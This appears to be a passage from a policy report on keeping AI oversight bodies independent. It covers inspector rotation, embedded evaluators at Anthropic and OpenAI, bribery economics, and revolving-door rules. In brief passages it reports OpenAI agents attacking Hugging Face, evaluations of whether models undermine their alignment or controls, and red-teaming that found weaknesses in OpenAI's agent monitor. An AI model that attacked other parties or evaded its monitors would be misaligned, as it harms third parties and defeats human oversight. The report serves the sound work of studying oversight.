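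## Rotating inspectors and office holders

After ten years at one developer, an inspector has friends there and thinks of its habits as normal. If she now doubts something she approved in her second year, reporting it means admitting her own mistake. Job security does not solve these problems and may make them worse. Moving inspectors from one company to another every few years addresses them, because a newcomer has no friends at the company and no past decisions to defend.

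The newcomer also knows far less. She has yet to learn which internal test has always given strange results, which engineers answer candidly, and where the company records its failures. Until she does, the company can mislead her without lying, by answering only the questions she asks.

Moving inspectors between firms ends their ties to one firm but keeps their general skills in the oversight body. Moving people out of the body altogether also loses those skills, though it makes room for recruits with recent industry experience and may spread public service motivation more widely. Drawing lots for postings doesn't limit how long people serve, but it prevents both the developer and the head of the oversight body from arranging for a sympathetic inspector to get a particular posting. A body could combine these methods by employing inspectors for a whole career, moving them every three years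 and drawing lots for each new posting.

SCSP's *Options for an AI Governance Entity*, a draft memo from an American think tank, considers a small permanent staff supported by rotating fellows from universities and companies. Fellows would cost less than permanent analysts and keep the body's knowledge up to date. But they would also bring conflicts of interest, and companies might hesitate to submit AI tools for review for fear of losing their intellectual property.

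### Office by lot in Athens

The best-known system of rotation in office is that of the Athenian council of 500, which in the fourth century BC prepared the assembly's business and supervised other officials. Each year the city chose the council's members by lot from male citizens over 30, taking 50 from each of ten tribes. A man could serve for one year at a time and at most twice in his life. Councillors were paid, which let poorer citizens take part. The *Constitution of the Athenians*, a work from Aristotle's school, puts the pay at five obols a day.

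The Athenians exempted some posts from rotation. They elected the official in charge of the water supply and their generals, who could serve year after year. A public slave with no fixed term tested silver coins in the market. An AI oversight body that rotated only its lay members would follow the same pattern.

### What studies of rotation found

Klaus Abbink tested rotation against bribery in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy* (2004). In his laboratory game, one participant played a firm and could send money to another who played an official. The official could then make a decision that benefited the firm and harmed other people. When Abbink paired participants at random in each round, bribes were almost half as large as when the same pairs stayed together, and bribery led to about two-thirds fewer harmful decisions. A firm cannot sue an official who takes a bribe and does nothing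 in return, so it has to rely on trust, which develops through repeated dealings.

The same logic could apply to favours that nobody would call bribes, such as early access to a model in return for a gentler draft report. But the officials in Abbink's game had nothing to learn about each new firm, so the experiment measures a benefit of rotation without its main drawback.

In the United States, federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks, on a schedule that the banks do not choose. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and colleagues compared the ratings that the two kinds of supervisor gave the same bank. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors, who partly reversed the downgrades by upgrading banks more often. More banks failed where state supervisors were especially lenient compared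 with their federal counterparts.

Agarwal and colleagues studied rotation between agencies, so their results do not show that individual inspectors become more lenient over time. They attributed the difference between agencies mainly to the weight state supervisors gave to the local economy, and partly to resources. A new inspector from the same agency would probably have shared her predecessor's priorities. For AI, having the British and American testing institutes take turns leading the examination of a developer might therefore be more useful than rotating staff within either institute.

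Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang come closer to measuring the effect of changing individuals in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (2014). In China, the partner who signs a company's audit must hand over to a colleague after five years. Lennox and colleagues used data on audit adjustments, the corrections that auditors make to a company's draft accounts. Adjustments were significantly more frequent in the incoming partner's first year, as one would expect if newcomers notice what their predecessors let pass. They were also more frequent in the outgoing partner's last year, apparently because partners take more care when they know that a successor will soon read their files. An oversight body can get this second benefit only if it sets the handover date in advance.

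The audit firm did not change, so the new partner inherited the files and probably some of the team. A complete change may be riskier. Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy (2004), in *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, found that American companies were more likely to publish fraudulent accounts in the first three years with a new audit firm. Companies planning fraud may also be more likely to change auditors, so the new firms' unfamiliarity with their clients may not be the whole explanation. Still, the two studies suggest replacing the lead inspector while keeping most of her team.

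### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations inspectors full-time at nuclear power plants, usually at least two to a site, and has long limited each to seven years at any one plant. An inspector who reaches the limit can move to another plant or another job in the commission, so the NRC loses her knowledge of that plant but keeps her experience. Specialists from its regional offices also visit and can question what the resident inspectors have come to accept.

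Federal rules require the plant's owner to give inspectors office space and "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". The owner must also make sure its staff don't announce an inspector's arrival. The NRC chooses and pays the inspectors. It recovers most of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates, so the industry largely funds the inspections, but no plant has a say in who carries them out.

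Seven years would be a long posting at an AI company. A reactor can run for decades with the same basic design, so most of what an inspector learns about it stays true, but an AI developer replaces its models several times a year. An inspector who had arrived at OpenAI when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022 would still have three years left. She would have watched a small research company grow into one of the world's most valuable businesses, and might have come to take some pride in that.

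### Three developers and six inspectors

Suppose an oversight body has six inspectors and stations two at each of three developers. Each inspector spends her first six months at a firm learning how the firm works, which leaves her little time to find problems. The table compares one-year and three-year postings over three years, assuming the body staggers handovers so that a developer's two inspectors never change at the same time.

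| | One-year postings | Three-year postings |
|---|---|---|
| Total inspector-months | 216 | 216 |
| Months spent learning | 108 | 36 |
| Months of informed inspection | 108 | 180 |
| New arrivals at each developer | 6 | 2 |
| Longest wait for a newcomer who has learned the firm | 12 months | 24 months |

One-year postings reduce informed inspection by 72 months, as much as two inspectors could do in three years if they needed no time to learn. But all six inspectors get to inspect every developer, and if one wrongly approves a safeguard, a new inspector will know enough to catch the mistake within one year instead of two.

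Staggering matters under either schedule. With staggered one-year postings, each developer always has one informed inspector and one who is still learning. If both changed on the same day, the developer would have no informed inspector for half of every year. With staggered three-year postings, both inspectors are informed two-thirds of the time.

Three-year postings look better on these figures, unless the body has strong reason to suspect that its inspectors are doing favours for developers. Their advantage would shrink if newcomers learned faster. If good handover notes cut the learning period to two months, inspectors on one-year postings would spend only 24 more months on learning than those on three-year postings. Inspectors returning to a developer they already knew would also need less time. But six people who keep taking over one another's work may be reluctant to embarrass a colleague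 who will soon be reviewing theirs.

An oversight body can get some of the benefit of rotation without moving anyone. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (Wills, 2025) borrows from bank supervision the idea of examining one issue across several firms at once. A team that tested how all three developers monitor their own agents would soon notice a weakness that the inspectors at one of them had come to think of as normal.

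### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer with access much like an employee's. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to host such evaluators, and Sam Altman soon promised that OpenAI would too. Embedded evaluators resemble the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors, but the developers control far more of the terms.

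AI developers choose their own inspectors, and Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that this made experts worry about independence. In many cases, OpenAI also approves each member of the chosen team, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI.

Anthropic's first choice for embedded evaluation was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each said they expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for now, but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. On the day of the announcement, more than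 100 AI researchers published a letter arguing that evaluators should have no other significant business with frontier developers.

Accenture does not appear to meet that condition. Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group with Accenture the previous December, and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude, Anthropic's model. A damaging report on Claude could therefore cost Accenture sales. Accenture will also evaluate other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. This would let Accenture compare their practices, but those developers may also look at how it treated Anthropic before hiring it.

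The non-profit METR was in talks with Anthropic to take part at its own expense. That would remove the financial dependence, although David Sacks and other critics object to METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

OpenAI named four organisations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
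- Transluce will review OpenAI's internal alignment tests over six weeks, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and test its monitoring.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

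Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work. He cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

The assessors have less access than OpenAI's employees. Apollo may talk only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, and must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches its team, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. This prospect gives an assessor who hopes for a longer second visit a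 reason to be tactful during the first.

If it took six months to learn how a developer works, Apollo's and Transluce's visits would both end before their people knew OpenAI well. A team with one narrow question needs less time, and Apollo has already worked with OpenAI on several studies. But rotation is meant to break ties such as a history of joint research, so Apollo's past work with OpenAI helps it start quickly but also makes it less of an outsider.

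A short stay also limits how much evidence people can read. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. But even a brief visit can be useful, since the researchers still published findings that OpenAI might have preferred not to publicise.

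The work completed since September has also been short or done from outside the companies. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. It also reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and found several new weaknesses. Apollo did not say when its four months would begin, according to UA.News's *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

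Many terms are unsettled or unpublished. Anthropic said in September that it was still working out many details, and Reuters reported in October that these included what Faculty may see and how it will report. The full contracts are private. Neither company has announced a maximum stay for individual evaluators or said who takes over when a pilot ends. It is also unclear who pays for the work of Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire.

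The lack of a planned successor matters because a newcomer can catch a predecessor's mistakes only if she can see what the predecessor saw. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Apollo may explain publicly what it could not assess, so the next team would know where to look, but reading Apollo's unredacted notes at OpenAI's premises would help that team more.

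Developers have their own reason to dislike rotation, since an evaluator who moves to a rival takes their secrets with her. Reuters reports talks about having company employees observe evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. That bar would still let an evaluator work at one developer after another. Bank and nuclear inspectors also carry secrets from firm to firm, but they are public officials, and the law punishes officials who disclose such secrets. Rotation between rival developers would therefore be easier to arrange if the evaluators worked for a government institute.

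An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat showed that private evaluators can be made more independent of the companies they examine. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported illegal emissions as legal. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues describe a reform that assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent other auditors to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied with the limits, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment combined several changes, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from random assignment alone.

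In the AI version, developers would pay into a common fund, and a body they do not control would use it to hire evaluators and assign them by lot. Anthropic's support for pooled funding is a step in that direction. A shortage of evaluators would make the lottery less effective, though. If only four organisations were qualified to examine a developer and two had business with it, the lottery would choose between the other two, and the developer would have a good idea of who would examine it.

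## Low pay, short terms and the next employer

Assigning inspectors by lot stops a developer from choosing who examines it, but the developer can still hire an inspector afterwards. Whether the prospect of being hired affects her work depends on her current pay, how long she expects to stay in the post and how likely anyone is to notice if she favours the developer. Economists first worked out how these factors interact for ordinary bribery.

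### When a salary deters bribery

Becker and Stigler (1974) argued in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* that a government can deter bribery by paying officials more than they could earn elsewhere, because dismissal then costs a corrupt official money.

Suppose a developer offers a tester a bribe, *b*, to leave a dangerous result out of her report. She earns *w*, could earn *v* elsewhere and has *T* years left in the job. If someone discovers the bribe, which happens with probability *p*, she forfeits it and spends those *T* years earning *v*. Honesty pays if

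*p*(*w* − *v*)*T* ≥ (1 − *p*)*b*

The left side is the pay she can expect to lose by taking the bribe, and the right side is what she can expect to gain. With a 10% chance of detection, a $500,000 bribe and five years left, the right side is $450,000. The left side reaches $450,000 only if her salary is $900,000 a year more than she could earn elsewhere, since 0.1 × $900,000 × 5 = $450,000.

The table gives the margin over the outside option that would deter the same $500,000 bribe in other circumstances.

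| Chance of detection | 10 years left | 5 years left | 1 year left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $450,000 | $900,000 | $4.5 million |
| 25% | $150,000 | $300,000 | $1.5 million |
| 50% | $50,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 |

No testing institute could pay $900,000 a year above the market rate. But an institute could have a second team repeat a sample of its tests. If that raised the chance of detection to 50%, the extra pay needed would fall to $100,000 a year.

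Becker and Stigler also suggested that a government could recover the cost of high wages by charging officials an entrance fee. An institute short of recruits would struggle to charge one, but it could hold back part of their pay and give it to them as a bonus for completing a term honestly. The scholarships that Nguyen and colleagues recommend, which recruits would earn through public service, could have a similar effect, because a graduate who had to repay $100,000 if the institute dismissed her for misconduct would have more to lose.

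Becker and Stigler preferred rewarding successful enforcement to penalising misconduct, according to a passage quoted in *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* (2021). Such rewards are riskier in a testing institute, where offering one for every dangerous finding would encourage testers to exaggerate.

### When dismissal means a pay rise

For many AI experts, *v* is greater than *w*. If an engineer on a government salary of $150,000 could earn $1 million at a developer, dismissal would raise her income by $850,000 a year. The left side of the condition is then negative, so the threat of losing her salary gives her no reason to refuse even a small bribe.

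She has other reasons to refuse. Someone who gives up $850,000 a year to test models presumably cares about the results, and taking a bribe would spoil the work she made the sacrifice for. She would also risk prison and a scandal that might end her career in industry. If she had planned to spend ten years there, earning $800,000 a year more than she could after a scandal, a 10% chance of detection would cost her $800,000 on average, which is more than the $450,000 she could expect to gain.

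Good job prospects elsewhere can therefore keep an official honest, but only if misconduct would damage those prospects. Future employers would probably avoid someone who took bribes, but a developer has much less reason to avoid an evaluator who was lenient towards it.

Short terms further weaken the threat of dismissal. If an official has three months left and a 10% chance of being caught, deterring a $500,000 bribe would take a margin of $18 million a year, which no realistic salary could provide. Contract staff at the EU AI Office will be in this position near the end of their sixth and final year, when they will also be looking for work.

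### A job offer without a bargain

A future job can work like a bribe that a company pays later. Suppose an official earns $150,000 a year, could earn $200,000 in most other jobs, and would earn $500,000 at a particular developer. If a lenient report on that developer raised her chance of getting the job by 20 percentage points, and she expected to stay for five years, writing it would be worth 0.2 × ($500,000 − $200,000) × 5 = $300,000 to her.

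The official only has to notice whom the developer hires and guess what it likes, so neither side has to propose anything. Her guess would affect her behaviour even if the developer in fact hired people for their ability and never thought about their reports. The chance of detection is close to zero because there is no payment or promise to discover, and taking the job is legal.

Section 208, the US federal recusal law, also applies to the interests of any organisation with which an official is negotiating a job. It does not cover an official who hopes for an offer but has not yet spoken to anyone.

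An official may face the strongest conflict of interest when her best chance of a large salary depends on one company's goodwill. Such officials are more likely to be policy specialists or managers than leading researchers. An engineer whom every developer wants to hire has better outside options but gains little by pleasing any one developer.

The opposing view is that officials impress employers by being strict. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traces this view to two economists writing in 1995. Che argued that if companies hire former officials for their technical knowledge, officials have a reason to build that knowledge in office and will enforce the rules harder as a result. Salant added that an official may enforce aggressively to show how good she is. On this view, the prospect of a private job makes a poorly paid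 official work harder for the public. If companies instead want her contacts and goodwill, she has a reason to do them favours.

### Patent examiners and SEC lawyers

American patent examiners often leave after a few years for law firms that file patent applications. An examiner with two years' experience earned about $75,000 to $104,000 in 2024, while a newly qualified patent attorney could earn up to $160,000. Examiners know which firm filed each application, and their supervisors approve most decisions with little scrutiny.

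Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked more than a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and the firms that later hired those examiners. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to their future employers. These patents received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, a sign that the examiners had accepted weaker applications. Because the patent office assigns applications almost at random within each speciality, the examiners could not have produced this pattern by choosing easy applications.

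An examiner might approve a firm's applications and later work there because they prefer that firm, so Tabakovic and Wollmann looked at firms that never hired the examiner but were in the same postcode area as the one that did. These firms received 6.2% to 11% more patents than would otherwise be expected. The leniency was also greatest in years when firms were hiring. Examiners who later left were more lenient towards firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to look for work, but examiners who stayed were not.

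These results support the view that the prospect of a future job encourages leniency. They don't show that anyone made a deal, and Tabakovic and Wollmann note that an unspoken understanding would produce the same pattern.

The study of lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, mostly supports the opposite view. deHaan and colleagues followed 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. By the time data collection ended, 31% had left for private law firms. The lawyers who left had brought cases that were, on average, no weaker than their colleagues' cases, and where the SEC won damages, the amounts were larger.

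The toughest results came from lawyers who later joined firms that specialised in defending clients against the SEC. Lawyers who joined a firm at the 75th percentile on this measure, rather than a middling one, were associated with 28% higher damages and a 7.4% increase in the likelihood of charging the chief executive. deHaan and colleagues found similar results after allowing for education, experience and the likelihood of leaving, which makes it less likely that the pattern arises only because abler lawyers both win more and get better jobs.

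They also checked six situations in which lawyers should have been most tempted to do favours. Enforcement was weaker on some measures in two of them: when the lawyer worked in Washington, close to senior officials, and when the future employer already had many former SEC staff. They found no such weakening in the lawyer's last year in office, which is some evidence against the worry that people become lenient as they prepare to leave.

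The study covers only cases the SEC had already decided to bring, so it would miss any favour done earlier, when an official decided not to pursue a company. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, made this point in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*. His group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached court.

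Both findings can be right, because the employers wanted different things. A patent firm wants its clients' applications approved, while a law firm that defends companies in court wants skilled litigators and can lose business if the SEC stops suing people. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues more generally that the merits of the revolving door differ between agencies.

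AI testing probably has elements of both. A tester who finds a way round a model's safeguards has shown a skill that developers pay for, so the prospect of a private job should encourage her to look hard. The same prospect may discourage the officials who decide on the published findings from calling the weakness serious or recommending that a release be delayed. The danger is probably greater, then, among directors and policy staff than among technical testers, though no one has studied this at an AI oversight body.

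### Officials who hold down their own pay

Studies of people who have already changed jobs can't show what those people hoped for while they were still in office. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) gets around this problem by using a pay threshold. For one year after leaving, senior American officials may not contact their former agency on anyone else's behalf to seek official action, or represent or advise foreign entities. Officials count as senior if their basic pay is at least 86.5% of a set rate on the government's executive pay scale, so those who plan to leave for industry have a reason to stay just below that amount.

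Federal payroll records from 2004 to 2021 show an unusual cluster of staff paid just below the threshold in 35 agencies. In those agencies, about 31% of staff near the threshold appear to have held down their pay by passing up promotions and accepting smaller rises, giving up around $11,000 a year on average. The SEC was exempt from the rule until 2013, and its staff began to cluster below the threshold only after the exemption ended. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* found the same behaviour among congressional staff after a 2007 law imposed a one-year contact ban on those who earned at least 75% of a member's salary.

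This is good evidence that many officials think about their next job while in office. Kalmenovitz and colleagues conclude that it also makes them lenient, because a typical agency with clustering imposed 51% fewer paperwork regulations, and the ones it did impose were less burdensome. This finding supports the leniency view, but much less firmly than the patent study does, because agencies differ in many other ways and fewer forms may mean better drafting rather than favours.

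### Moves between developers and oversight bodies

The table lists publicly reported moves by named people. In autumn 2025, Transformer reported the moves to the British institute and the EU AI Office but did not give a date for each one.

| Person | From | To | Date | Main rule that applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | US AI Safety Institute | April 2024 | Normally a year's recusal from matters involving the former organisation |
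| Elizabeth Kelly | US AI Safety Institute | Anthropic | Left February 2025, joined March 2025 | Limits on contact with government after leaving |
| Collin Burns | Research posts at OpenAI and Anthropic | CAISI | April 2026; out within days | Normally a year's recusal, as for Christiano |
| Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind | UK AI Security Institute | By autumn 2025 | Civil service rules on declaring and managing interests |
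| Jade Leung | OpenAI | UK AI Security Institute | By autumn 2025 | As for Irving |
| Simon Möller | Google | EU AI Office | By autumn 2025 | EU staff may not handle matters in which a personal interest could impair their independence |

People also move between oversight bodies. Friederike Grosse-Holz went from the British institute to the EU AI Office, and at least two people went the other way.

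Five of the six moves in the table brought experience from a developer's side into government. People usually worry that such recruits will sympathise with their old employers. deHaan and colleagues tested this with a smaller set of SEC cases and found no systematic difference between lawyers who had come from private firms and other lawyers. But those lawyers had not worked for the companies they were suing, whereas an evaluator who joins from a developer may have to evaluate their former employer.

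Kelly's move is the one that fits the theory of the deferred bribe, since she went from testing developers to working for one. She was the first director of the American institute, which reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic during her year in charge to test their models before release (Digital Watch, *US AI Safety Institute director steps down amid uncertainty*). She left soon after President Trump took office and joined Anthropic as head of "beneficial deployments" (Goldman, 2026, *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*). The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump* dates her arrival to March.

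None of these reports contains evidence that she favoured Anthropic. The institute made a similar agreement with OpenAI, and submitting to tests does not obviously benefit a company, although government attention may help its reputation. The change of administration is also enough to explain why she left.

Federal law let Kelly take the job but limited what she could do in it. A former official may never contact the government on a new employer's behalf about a specific matter, such as a contract, on which she personally worked. For two years, she also may not do so about specific matters that were under her responsibility in her last year in government. The one-year ban on contacting her old agency would also have applied to Kelly if her basic pay was above the threshold. Presidents have added limits through ethics pledges, including those of 2009, 2017 and 2021, which Open Casebook's *Revolving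 Doors* describes. Trump revoked Biden's pledge on his first day back in office, shortly before Kelly left.

An outsider could test for favours by comparing how an evaluator treated her future employer with how she treated its rivals. Tabakovic and Wollmann had a million decisions to compare. CAISI had completed just over 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to Goldman, and has since stopped publishing its findings on particular models. The lack of evidence of favours at CAISI therefore does little to show whether they occur.

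Larger counts of job changes don't solve this problem. Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) lists more than 100 former senior officials who went on to AI companies, but the employers include chipmakers, investment firms and consultancies, and the officials come from across the executive branch. The researchers searched for people who had made this move, so their list can't be used to calculate what share of officials did.

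Moves between government and AI companies can do damage even when nobody does any favours. Goldman suggests that Anthropic's hiring of former Biden officials may have worsened its relations with Trump's technology advisers. The administration soon treated Burns's time at the company as a reason to remove him.

### What a cooling-off period can do

A cooling-off period can restrict either contact or employment. A contact ban lets a former official join a developer immediately but stops her from lobbying her old colleagues, while an employment ban stops her from working for the developer until the period ends.

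American law relies on contact bans, which leave much of a former official's work for a new employer unrestricted. When Robert Khuzami, the SEC's former head of enforcement, joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, he could not appear before the SEC for a year, but he could still advise his colleagues and their clients behind the scenes, according to POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm*. A contact ban would barely affect a developer that hires an evaluator to improve its models, so it does little to stop her from trying to please the developer while she is still testing its models.

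The British and European rules can also restrict employment. Former British civil servants may need permission for a new job for up to two years after they leave, depending on their seniority and previous work, and the government can impose a waiting period. Former EU officials must declare any new job they take within two years of leaving. If the job is related to their last three years of work and could conflict with the institution's interests, the institution can forbid it or attach conditions. Under both systems, each case is decided separately, so a recruit cannot be sure in advance which jobs she will be allowed to take afterward.

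Bans on taking certain jobs after leaving office do affect where people work next. In *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection*, Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues (2026) studied American state legislators, whom most states now bar from lobbying for a time after they leave. The laws cut the share who became lobbyists within a year by 3.9 percentage points, from 6.1%, and the share who did so within two years by 5.4 points, from 9.4%.

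Whether bans improve decisions is less clear. Fisman and colleagues cite research showing that municipal bonds became less complex after states restricted the later jobs of the officials who issue them. This suggests that the banks selling the bonds had less influence. An earlier study of electricity regulators found only limited effects on prices.

The laws also discouraged people from standing for office. The average number of new candidates fell by about 15%, from 0.92 to 0.78. The fall was largest among moderates and independents, probably because people with strong political convictions care less about what they will earn afterwards. A strict ban in AI oversight could likewise leave a body with recruits who hold unusually strong views about AI but are not necessarily the best testers.

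Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate a much smaller effect on federal recruitment. In their model, abolishing the one-year restrictions on senior staff would raise recruitment by 0.1% and leniency by 1.3%. These figures are rough, since leniency rose by almost 3% in an earlier version, summarised in Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023). The restrictions also still let people take the job they want, so the estimates provide little evidence about the effect of an employment ban.

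An employment ban would cost an AI engineer far more. If she could earn $1 million at a developer but has to spend a year at a university on $200,000, she loses $800,000. If she had served for four years on $150,000 a year, that equals a pay cut of $200,000 for each year of service, more than her whole salary. Someone who would only just have accepted the job without the ban would turn it down.

Continuing her public salary during the year would help, but if she could not take other work, she would still be $850,000 worse off than at the developer. The salary would do more for an official whose best private offer is $250,000, cutting that official's loss to $100,000. Pay from the developer during the wait would remove the loss but also most of the ban's effect, so the rules should forbid it.

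A narrower ban would be easier to justify. An evaluator who had spent three years examining one developer could have to wait a year before joining that company, but remain free to join the others. This would give her less reason to please the company she was examining and would restrict her little, though she might then be tempted to be harsh on it to impress its rivals. For a director or anyone else who deals with every developer, a year's ban on joining any of them seems reasonable if the body pays her salary throughout.

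The ban should depend on the evaluator's duties rather than her salary, since officials can hold down their pay to stay below a threshold. The top of the ordinary federal pay scale is also more than $20,000 below the current threshold, so many well-paid technical staff would never reach it.

Short terms make paid waiting periods expensive. An institute with 100 evaluators who each stayed two years would lose about 50 a year. If everyone who left took a one-year waiting period paid at $150,000, the institute would spend $7.5 million a year on former staff, or three-quarters of CAISI's current budget. If evaluators stayed ten years, the same policy would cost $1.5 million a year.
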